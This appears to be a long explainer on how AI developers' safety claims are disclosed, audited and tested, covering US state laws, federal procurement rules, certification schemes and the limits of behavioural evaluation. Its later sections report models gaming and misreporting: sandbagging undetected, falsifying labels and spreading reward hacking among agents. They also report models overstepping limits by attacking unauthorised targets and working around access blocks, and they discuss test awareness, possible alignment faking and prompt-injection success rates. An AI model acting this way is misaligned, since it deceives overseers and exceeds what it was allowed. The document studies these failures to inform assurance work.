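Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. AI developers have much of the technical knowledge needed to choose well, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those safeguards. Public bodies then verify the developers' claims, and legislators can use the evidence to write better laws later.

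SB 53 gives the state a few ways to check on developers. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must regularly send the office a summary of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of their models. Employees who work on these risks can report violations, and the law forbids retaliation against them.

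Officials can use this information to compare a developer's claims with what happened. But the law does not provide for routine audits or government testing of models, so verification depends largely on an incident occurring or an employee speaking up. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. They call the law a critical first step and think its main value is the evidence it produces.

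Under this arrangement, customers can read only what the public can read, and the incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated report on incidents each year, so a hospital could read it without learning that one of the incidents involved the model it uses.

### New York and Illinois

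New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The amended act (New York State Senate, 2026) requires the same kinds of framework and transparency report as California's law, and it has the same ban on false statements, including the good-faith exemption.

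New York will require developers to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a statement with the state every two years that names their owners and contacts, and can be fined $1,000 a day if they fail to correct false information in it. The statement includes nothing about their models. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can add reporting requirements, so New York could ask for more detail without passing another law.

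The amendment to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. More importantly, the original bill had required large developers to hire outside auditors and report to the attorney general every year, but a later amendment removed this requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's policy report had also recommended third-party audits.

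*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an independent auditor will examine each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with the bill's transparency and risk-management requirements, and will assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor may see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days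 of receiving it.

This adds the outside check that California and New York left out, and it requires someone to sign the result. The auditor still checks, among other things, whether the developer complied with a framework that the developer wrote. A developer whose framework promises little could pass more easily than one whose framework promises a lot, so readers will need to look at the framework as well as the auditor's conclusion.

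Illinois uses New York's scale of penalties and applies it to a developer that skips the audit. The New York and Illinois texts both rule out a private right of action, so a customer cannot sue under them. California likewise leaves penalties to its attorney general. A customer that loses money by relying on a false framework would need another legal basis for a claim, such as its contract.

### What federal agencies must request

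OMB director Vought's (2025) memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04) sets out what US federal agencies are to request when they buy a large language model. It carries out an executive order against what President Trump called "woke AI", and aims to ensure that models are truthful and politically neutral. It leaves security mostly to other rules.

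Agencies must request at least four things in every solicitation for a language model:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which often summarises training, known risks and test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles.

Large developers publish most of this already, so the minimum adds little to what a careful buyer could find online. The optional list is more demanding. An agency that needs more assurance, perhaps because members of the public will use the system, can ask for:

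- details of training, including system prompts, content filters, adversarial testing and any work done outside the United States;
- the results and methods of bias tests, and scores for accuracy and honesty;
- the controls that let the agency adjust the model, compare its outputs or trace its sources;
- any changes that a vendor made to another firm's model.

An agency can ask for test results and system prompts, neither of which is on the AI Act's Annex XII list of information for European integrators. It can also ask about changes made by other firms, since an integrator can alter a model's behaviour after the developer has tested it.

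Vought advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, requirements that force a vendor to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. This makes sense for most purchases, since few agencies could learn much about a model's neutrality from its weights, and each extra copy would need protection. But it leaves agencies dependent on the vendor's account of how the model was trained and on whatever tests they can run without access to its internals.

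Agencies that buy through a reseller or integrator may get less information, because what the seller can provide depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Vought told agencies to take account of this when applying the requirements. Otherwise, a small integrator could end up promising documents it cannot obtain.

The memorandum does not require anyone to sign a separate statement about the documents or have an outsider check them. Six weeks after issuing it, Vought used a second memorandum to withdraw the requirement for a signed statement about secure software development. An agency must still ask for a chatbot's user guides, but neither memorandum requires it to get a signed statement about the vendor's security practices.

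### Why it matters that a requirement is "material"

Vought also told agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment" under the contract, meaning that the government would not have bought the product, or would not pay for it, if it knew the vendor had failed to meet them. An agency can then end the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a problem.

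Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) warns that contractors could also face suspension or exclusion from government work and liability under the False Claims Act. The Act lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. A vendor that invoiced the government while knowingly hiding a breach of a material requirement could be liable even if its chatbot worked.

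In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that calling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant to whether it is material, but does not automatically settle the question. Courts also consider how the government behaves. If agencies kept paying vendors that they knew had not supplied the required documents, it would be harder to argue later that the documents were material.

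The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows how one agency turned the memorandum into a contract clause. The clause, dated April 2026, is closer to an attestation than the memorandum is. The contractor warrants that it used reasonably designed processes to promote factual outputs, and promises that by default the system will not favour any party, ideology or viewpoint. It must also document known failures and, although the clause is about bias, describe its data handling, privacy protections and relevant security controls.

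The clause also requires the contractor to give advance written notice of material changes to the model, its training data or its safety policies if those changes are reasonably likely to affect the outputs. Once a year the contractor must verify again that the system complies, and it must give the department a summary if asked. It must also include these terms in its contracts with subcontractors at every tier, who could include the model's developer.

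If the contractor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the breach within a set period, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or record the failure in its evaluation of the contractor's performance. None of the state laws gives customers such direct remedies.

The clause has limits as a model for others. The accuracy warranty covers the contractor's processes, so a false answer does not by itself breach it. The neutrality promise covers the outputs, but people will disagree about what counts as favouring a viewpoint. The contractor also does the yearly verification itself. The department does require tests for accuracy, bias and security before a system goes into use, but does not say who should run them.

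The clause covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function, so office software with a minor AI element may be exempt. It also leaves out the management and operating contracts under which contractors run most of the department's laboratories. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### From documents to a statement that a customer can use

| Rule | Who receives what | Who signs | Who checks | Cost of a false statement |
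|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 53, in force | Integrators get a description of the model, regulators get test results on request, and the public gets a training summary | Nobody | The Commission, if it chooses | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Articles 13 and 47, from December 2027 | Customers get instructions for high-risk systems, and authorities can see a declaration of conformity | The system's provider, often an integrator | The provider itself, or an outside body for some systems | Up to 3% or €15 million for a breach; 1% or €7.5 million for misleading an authority |
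| California SB 53, in force | The public gets a framework and model reports, and the state gets incident reports | Nobody | No routine check | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Nobody, for the framework and reports | No routine audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, audits from January 2028 | Much the same, plus a published audit report | The lead auditor | An independent auditor, every year | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
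| US M-26-04 and the Energy Department's clause | The agency that buys the model gets documents, and more on request | The contractor, through the contract | Mainly the contractor | Withheld payment, termination and possible False Claims Act liability |

A customer would want a specific claim about the system it is buying, a signature, an outside check and a remedy it can use itself. Each of these appears somewhere in the table, but no entry has all four. Illinois will require a signature and an outside check, but for a report about catastrophic risk that gives customers no right to sue. The Department of Energy has a remedy but relies largely on its contractor's own tests.

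The hospital is outside most of these arrangements. If it buys a general-purpose assistant to summarise notes, it can read the developer's published framework, system card and summary of training data, and may find useful information in all of them. But the developer did not address any of these documents to the hospital, and no officer signed for the version the hospital will use. The hospital has to negotiate for anything more.

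## Independent audits and certificates

A hospital that asks a software supplier to prove its security will often receive an independent auditor's report. The auditor may have seen logs, contracts and staff records that the hospital will never see. But the supplier usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides which products the audit covers, so the hospital has to find out what the auditor examined before relying on the conclusion.

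### How an auditor reaches an opinion

A common report of this kind is the SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how a service company protects its systems and its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the rules.

Suppose the company that sells the hospital its note-summarising assistant orders a SOC 2 report. The company first decides which product, teams, data centres and dates the report will cover. The five categories of criteria are security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to add the others. The criteria are broad, and the company chooses how to meet them. For example, they call for limits on who can get into the system, and the company might set those limits by closing former employees'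 accounts within a day.

The company's managers then describe the system in writing and sign an assertion that the description is accurate and that their controls meet the criteria. A SOC 2 report is therefore a third-party attestation that includes a self-attestation by the company.

In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges only whether the controls were well designed on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. The auditor questions staff, watches them work, inspects records and repeats some of the controls.

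Auditors rarely check every record. If 300 employees left during the year, the auditor might pick 25 and check when the company closed their accounts. If the company closed 15 of the 300 accounts late, a random sample of 25 would miss all 15 about 26% of the time, and the auditor would report no problem.

If the sample does include a late closure, the auditor lists it as an exception, often with the company's explanation. The auditor then weighs the exceptions and gives an opinion. An unqualified opinion means the controls met the criteria in all important respects. A qualified opinion means they did so except for a named problem, and an adverse opinion means they fell short. An auditor that could not get enough evidence declines to give an opinion. An exception doesn't always lead to a qualified opinion, because another control may have limited the harm. The hospital should therefore read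 the test results even when the opinion is unqualified.

### What a customer should read in a SOC 2 report

The hospital should first check which dates the report covers. A report on the year to 30 September doesn't cover a feature that the supplier launched in November. Suppliers often fill the gap with a "bridge letter", in which they state that nothing important has changed since the period ended. The supplier signs this letter itself, so the hospital is again relying on self-attestation for that gap.

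A supplier may leave its own suppliers out of the audit, which accountants call the carve-out method. For an AI assistant, the excluded firms could include the model's host and its developer. The report has to list the excluded services and the controls those firms are assumed to operate. The hospital would need separate reports from those firms.

The report also lists the customer's duties, under the heading "complementary user entity controls". The hospital might have to remove departing staff from the system, turn on multi-factor authentication and review who can see which records. In giving an opinion, the auditor assumes that customers do these things. If the hospital never removes departing staff, a former nurse may still be able to read patients' notes, even though the supplier received an unqualified opinion.

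The hospital would learn little about the summaries from even a perfect SOC 2 report. The processing integrity category covers whether processing is complete and accurate, but it sets no acceptable rate of invented allergies. On security, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that conventional audits are mature and some leading developers commission them, but that outside checks on the protection of model weights and on attacks specific to AI are far less developed.

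### Certificates written for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard to which Microsoft's Copilot is certified, was published in December 2023. To earn a certificate, a company must write an AI policy, make people responsible for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls. The company can leave some out if it explains why in a "statement of applicability", so customers should ask to see that statement as well as the certificate.

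The auditor judges a management process. If the hospital's supplier had assessed the risk of invented allergies, taken some measures against it and recorded why it accepted the remaining risk, it could earn the certificate without the auditor testing any summaries.

HITRUST, a US certification body with many clients in health care, offers an AI security certificate that covers the controls on a particular system. Assessors check up to 44 requirements that address 13 threats, including prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. The requirements include encrypting AI assets, limiting what a model can access and running the firm's own security evaluations, such as red teaming, in which testers attack the system. The certificate adds to a general HITRUST assessment and lasts one or two years, depending on which assessment the firm chose.

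HITRUST certifies only deployed systems, so a developer cannot get a certificate for a model before it is deployed. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's model can apply even if it never fine-tuned the model, though it would probably rely on OpenAI for some controls, including the security of the training data. The certificate does not cover privacy, ethics or transparency. HITRUST supports its approach by citing certified organisations that reported no breach over two years. But organisations that volunteer for certification may have had better security to begin with, and that record is for HITRUST's general certificates rather than its AI certificate.

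AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also arranges insurance for them. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. AIUC-1 combines a review of the company's controls with tests of the agent itself, which testers must repeat at least every three months to keep the year-long certificate valid. The hospital could use AIUC-1 to learn how often an agent obeyed hidden instructions in a set of trials, though these trials have the same limits as all behavioural tests. It would learn much less about how the developer trained the underlying model or protects its weights. AIUC has a reason to measure risk accurately, because bad estimates cost insurers money, but it also needs companies to want its certificate.

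| Scheme | What the examiner judges | What it leaves out | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Whether controls worked over a past period | Failure rates for the model, and often the firm's own suppliers | No expiry date, but it covers only the stated period |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management process | How any particular model behaves | Normally three years, with yearly checks |
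| HITRUST AI security | Security controls on a deployed system | Privacy, ethics and transparency | One or two years |
| AIUC-1 | A company's controls and an agent's behaviour in tests | Most of what happens at the model's developer | One year, with tests at least every three months |

### Auditing the developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes auditing the companies at the top of the AI supply chain. It argues that an audit of a company further down is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited. Auditors would use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

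Under the proposal, an audit covers the whole company. A developer may run many versions of a model at once, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examined only the public product could correctly find it safe and miss a more dangerous internal system. A developer might also defend its public API well but store the model's weights carelessly, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the API's safeguards.

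Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how far readers can trust an audit's conclusion. Their cost figures are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and some internal documents | Most of what the company says |
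| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the insides of several systems, samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | That the samples are typical and the company isn't deliberately deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages, with authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
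| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections and chips to take apart | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked at about this level when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. Such an engagement would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the developer's own tests and check that staff had followed the release procedure and that the model it examined was the one customers were using. AAL-2 seems the lowest level at which a customer would get much more than a second opinion on the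 developer's account.

Under AAL-4, auditors assume that the developer has ample resources and will take any opportunity to cheat. It might train a model in secret, run a copy with the safeguards removed or show auditors only the favourable records. Several independently chosen teams would therefore inspect the company without warning and compare its known use of computing power with what its hardware could have done. They would use remote attestation and destroy samples of the chips involved to look for tampering. Employees could earn rewards for revealing hidden computing or theft. AAL-4 is intended for uses such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat. The paper describing AAL-4 called it infeasible as of January 2026, but said it might be ready by late 2027 if developers and others invested soon.

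Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, and two work for AIUC. These organisations could gain from a larger market for audits, but the paper openly describes what each level would miss. This makes it more useful to customers than a certificate that gives only a pass.

### How long an audit stays true

A developer can change its system prompt or connect a new tool the day after an audit ends. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's validity to depend on conditions as well as dates. Each certificate would name the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower status until the auditor reviewed the change.

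Auditors might examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major training run, release or serious incident as it happens, and use automated monitoring for settings and API behaviour, which can change daily.

Deciding which changes are material is difficult. If every adjustment to a filter suspended the certificate, customers would soon ignore the warnings. If the developer decided, it would have the same loophole that producers had under the US federal software form. The authors acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on a threshold. Until there is one, the hospital could put its own conditions in the contract, such as requiring notice whenever the model version changes.

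### How audits fail

In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed after hiding debts from investors in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Brundage and colleagues use Enron to show the danger of auditors depending on a few large clients. They suggest limiting how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, and mention that other fields use thresholds of 10% or 15%. But Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a limit for the whole firm would not have helped, though Enron mattered a great deal to Andersen's Houston office. Brundage and colleagues also propose strictly separating audits from consulting, which fits the case better because more than half of the $52 million that Enron paid Andersen in 2000 was for work other than the audit.

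The German payments company Wirecard failed in 2020, after €1.9 billion listed as cash in its accounts turned out to be missing. Its auditor, EY, had reportedly relied for years on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of confirming the balances directly with the bank. An auditor that accepts an AI developer's own test logs takes the same kind of risk.

Some auditors barely do the work. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the accounting firm BF Borgers with failing to follow auditing standards in work used in more than 1,500 company filings. According to the commission, the firm's staff copied papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and recorded meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accepted a permanent ban from practising before the commission. Customers of the audited companies would have struggled to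 tell these reports from genuine ones.

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell how much central payment achieved by itself. Auditing an AI system also takes more judgement than measuring emissions from a chimney. But the result is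 a strong reason to stop developers choosing and paying their own auditors.

A fund from insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay AI auditors in a similar way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* reports that AI companies have often paid the organisations that review them, and have hired away those organisations' staff with better pay. It proposes that the companies finance a separate non-profit, which would fund the reviewers. No developer could then reward a reviewer for a favourable report. Illinois's audit law, by contrast, leaves the developer to hire the auditor.

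There are also too few people to do these audits. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced models. They recommend a system for accrediting auditors and extra training for academic researchers. The shortage also makes independence harder to enforce, because many people who understand these systems have worked for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and let others with conflicts of interest do limited, disclosed tasks.

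Most evaluators have had only API access, though this may be changing. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees and to let them publish without editorial control, apart from limited redactions. Auditors could examine the most sensitive material inside secure hardware, which would protect the developer's secrets, but so far developers and evaluators have tried this only on small systems. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against the developer, as financial auditors do.

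A narrow scope can undermine an audit even when the auditor is honest. Before the Boeing 737 MAX entered service, the US aviation regulator left much of the certification work to Boeing's employees. Boeing made a flight-control system more powerful during development, and some of the officials responsible for approving the aircraft did not know about the change. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. AI auditors need the power to widen their inquiry when they learn of a change like this, and a contract that limits them to one version of a model would prevent them from doing so.

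### The developers' planned standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for advanced AI, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

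The companies first wanted federal oversight. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, writes that the White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, writes that Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

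The companies have tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Members of the working group disagreed about whether it should also test models itself, which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to face assessment at first, and some people in the industry feared that the standards would later keep such competitors out. The head of METR, which the new body might have to accredit, was reportedly a candidate for scientific adviser, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

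A common set of criteria and a list of accredited auditors would help customers even without legal backing. But the comparison with FINRA overstates the new body's authority. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine members or expel them from the business, and a government agency oversees its rules. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies plan to go ahead without government oversight and that nobody has set out the new body's enforcement powers. A developer that disliked an audit might leave. The founders hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and as of early December they do not appear to have done so.

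Consumer and AI safety groups want the government to set binding standards, make independent audits compulsory and leave states free to go further. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change how companies behave. Bogen thinks companies must also have a duty to fix what testers find, and testers need a way to tell the people affected. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests a compromise in which Congress would authorise an industry body and give it power to certify evaluators and enforce its rules. This arrangement would be much closer to FINRA than the companies' present plan is.

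Bills in Congress have moved towards the critics' position. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July, proposed independent audits under uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI backed the bill in September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills as of 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three has become law.

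Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on advanced AI, the SI Force, has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Few qualified people are available and they have no agreed standard to apply, so some developers may meet the deadline with audits that examine very little.

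## What tests allow a developer to state about behaviour

Suppose the hospital's supplier hires a qualified auditor, who runs the note-summarising assistant on 3,000 sample records and finds no invented allergies. These tests support a weaker claim than the one the supplier would like to make to customers, which is that the assistant never invents allergies.

### Four kinds of statement

Developers make four kinds of claim about how a system behaves, and each needs different evidence.

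| Statement | Example for the hospital's assistant | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do X | It can summarise a 200-page record | A success that others can repeat |
| It does Y at a measured rate in stated conditions | It invents an allergy in at most 0.1% of summaries of English discharge letters | Many independent trials in those conditions, and a reliable way to spot failures |
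| It never does Z | It never emails a patient's record to anyone | A control outside the model that makes Z impossible |
| It has no hidden aim | It isn't pursuing a goal that it conceals from the hospital | A dependable way to read a model's aims from its internal workings, which nobody has yet |

Most tests in system cards are behavioural evaluations, which judge a model by its outputs and actions without looking inside it. They are good at showing that a model can do something but much worse at showing that it can't, because the testers may not have found the right prompt or the model may have underperformed on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without alerting monitors built to catch this. A developer that says its model "cannot" help make a weapon is therefore claiming that it never will, which is harder to support.

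A statement of a failure rate has to specify what counted as a failure, how many trials the testers ran and under what settings. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs of a hacking test. The system card gives 55.4% for what appears to be the same test, with the model set to its maximum reasoning effort. Both figures may be right, but a customer who saw only one could not tell how much the rate depended on the setting.

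Developers can sometimes attest that a system never does something if the claim rests on something other than the model. For example, if an assistant has no connection to any email system, its developer can attest that it does not send email. This is a security claim about permissions, so it remains true whatever the model outputs.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Let p be the assistant's true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the auditor rejects any p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When n is large, this value is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 trials, the highest remaining failure rate is 0.1%.

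The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the assistant invents an allergy in no more than 0.1% of summaries. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. But the test result is also consistent with a rate of 0.1%, at which a service that handles a million calls a day could fail 1,000 times a day, and a hospital that produces 500 summaries a day could get one with an invented allergy every other day on average.

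To lower the bound to one failure a day at a million calls a day, the auditor would need three million trials without a failure. If a doctor took ten minutes to check each summary, checking them all would take 500,000 hours.

Testers often use other AI models to look for failures, and these graders miss some of them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used one to count how often models cheated in its evaluations, and it treats the counts as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm every case of cheating that its own tool found, but still warned that the figures were not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". If a grader catches only half of all failures, 3,000 trials with no detected failures support an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate, instead of 0.1%.

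### When use differs from the test

All this arithmetic assumes that the customer's use resembles the test, and it often doesn't.

The tasks a model is given in use may differ from those in the tests. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automatic reviewer had just blocked a command that the model, Astra, tried to run, and Astra never tried to get round the reviewer. In another test, the computer system itself blocked Astra, for example with an access-denied error, and Astra looked for a way round the obstacle in 19% of runs. A developer that had run only the reviewer test might have stated, in good faith, that its model respects restrictions.

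Small changes in the wording of instructions can also have a large effect on behaviour. According to OpenAI, the British institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500.

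Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asked Astra to label data for a study. When the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, those runs support an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of falsification. Without the explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, about eleven times that bound. So a bound that was correct for the prompts Apollo had tested did not hold when the prompt changed slightly.

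A customer cannot assume that stricter instructions will make every model cheat less. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest instructions cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to cheat.

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a job. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious error, a job of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one. A developer should therefore say whether its error rate is per step or per job. Whole jobs are also harder to test. In its largest simulation, OpenAI kept each past conversation fixed and had Astra produce only the final turn, so the test could miss problems that build up over several turns.

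Cheating can also spread among agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated once they had seen a teammate do it, and 94% did so if the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

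Failures like these come in clusters, so 3,000 runs may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent trials. In the extreme case, where every agent in a network of 256 behaves the same way, 3,000 runs amount to about 12 trials. If all 12 are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is 22%.

Testers may not know that their trials are connected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a cybersecurity test in which they were meant to be isolated.

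Attackers are the main reason that a system can fail more often in use than in tests, because they search for the inputs on which it fails. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to redirect it with instructions hidden in other people's content. Gray Swan, a security company, then tried 1,810 attacks selected from its public hacking contests. It estimated that an attacker who made 15 attempts at a given goal would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the previous model. A customer who had read only the 99.79% figure would probably have expected a safer system.

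Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, gives results from a larger contest in November 2026, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break through models' safeguards. The attempts succeeded 2.8% of the time overall and 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model. If attempts at the lower rate were independent, someone who made 1,000 of them would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A statement about attacks should therefore include how many attempts the attacker had.

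### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Testers look for this mainly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts.

OpenAI's largest simulation used 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Apollo's tests were less like ordinary work, and suspicions of a test appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

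These percentages count only suspicions the model wrote down. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor did and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The true rate of test awareness could be higher, and nobody can currently say by how much.

Test results can still be useful when models show signs of test awareness. When OpenAI excluded every task in which Astra or Sol had shown such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misconduct than Sol. Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In the British institute's hacking challenges, Astra often considered whether its targets were simulated. If it attacked them only because it thought they were, the results are weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

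A developer can report how often the model showed signs of detecting that it was being tested, and whether the failure rate changes when those runs are left out. The developer can't correct the failure rate for this awareness, because nobody knows how the model would have behaved without it.

### Claims about hidden aims

Test awareness most weakens the claim that a model has no hidden aim. A model that conceals an aim throughout a test produces the same record as a model that never had one, so running more of the same tests doesn't distinguish them. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, questions OpenAI's evidence that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and does not rule out that Astra is faking good behaviour.

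*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) builds a general argument about regulation from this problem. It calls a safety claim "fragile" if independent examiners cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true, but the paper argues that readers give it more weight than the evidence justifies.

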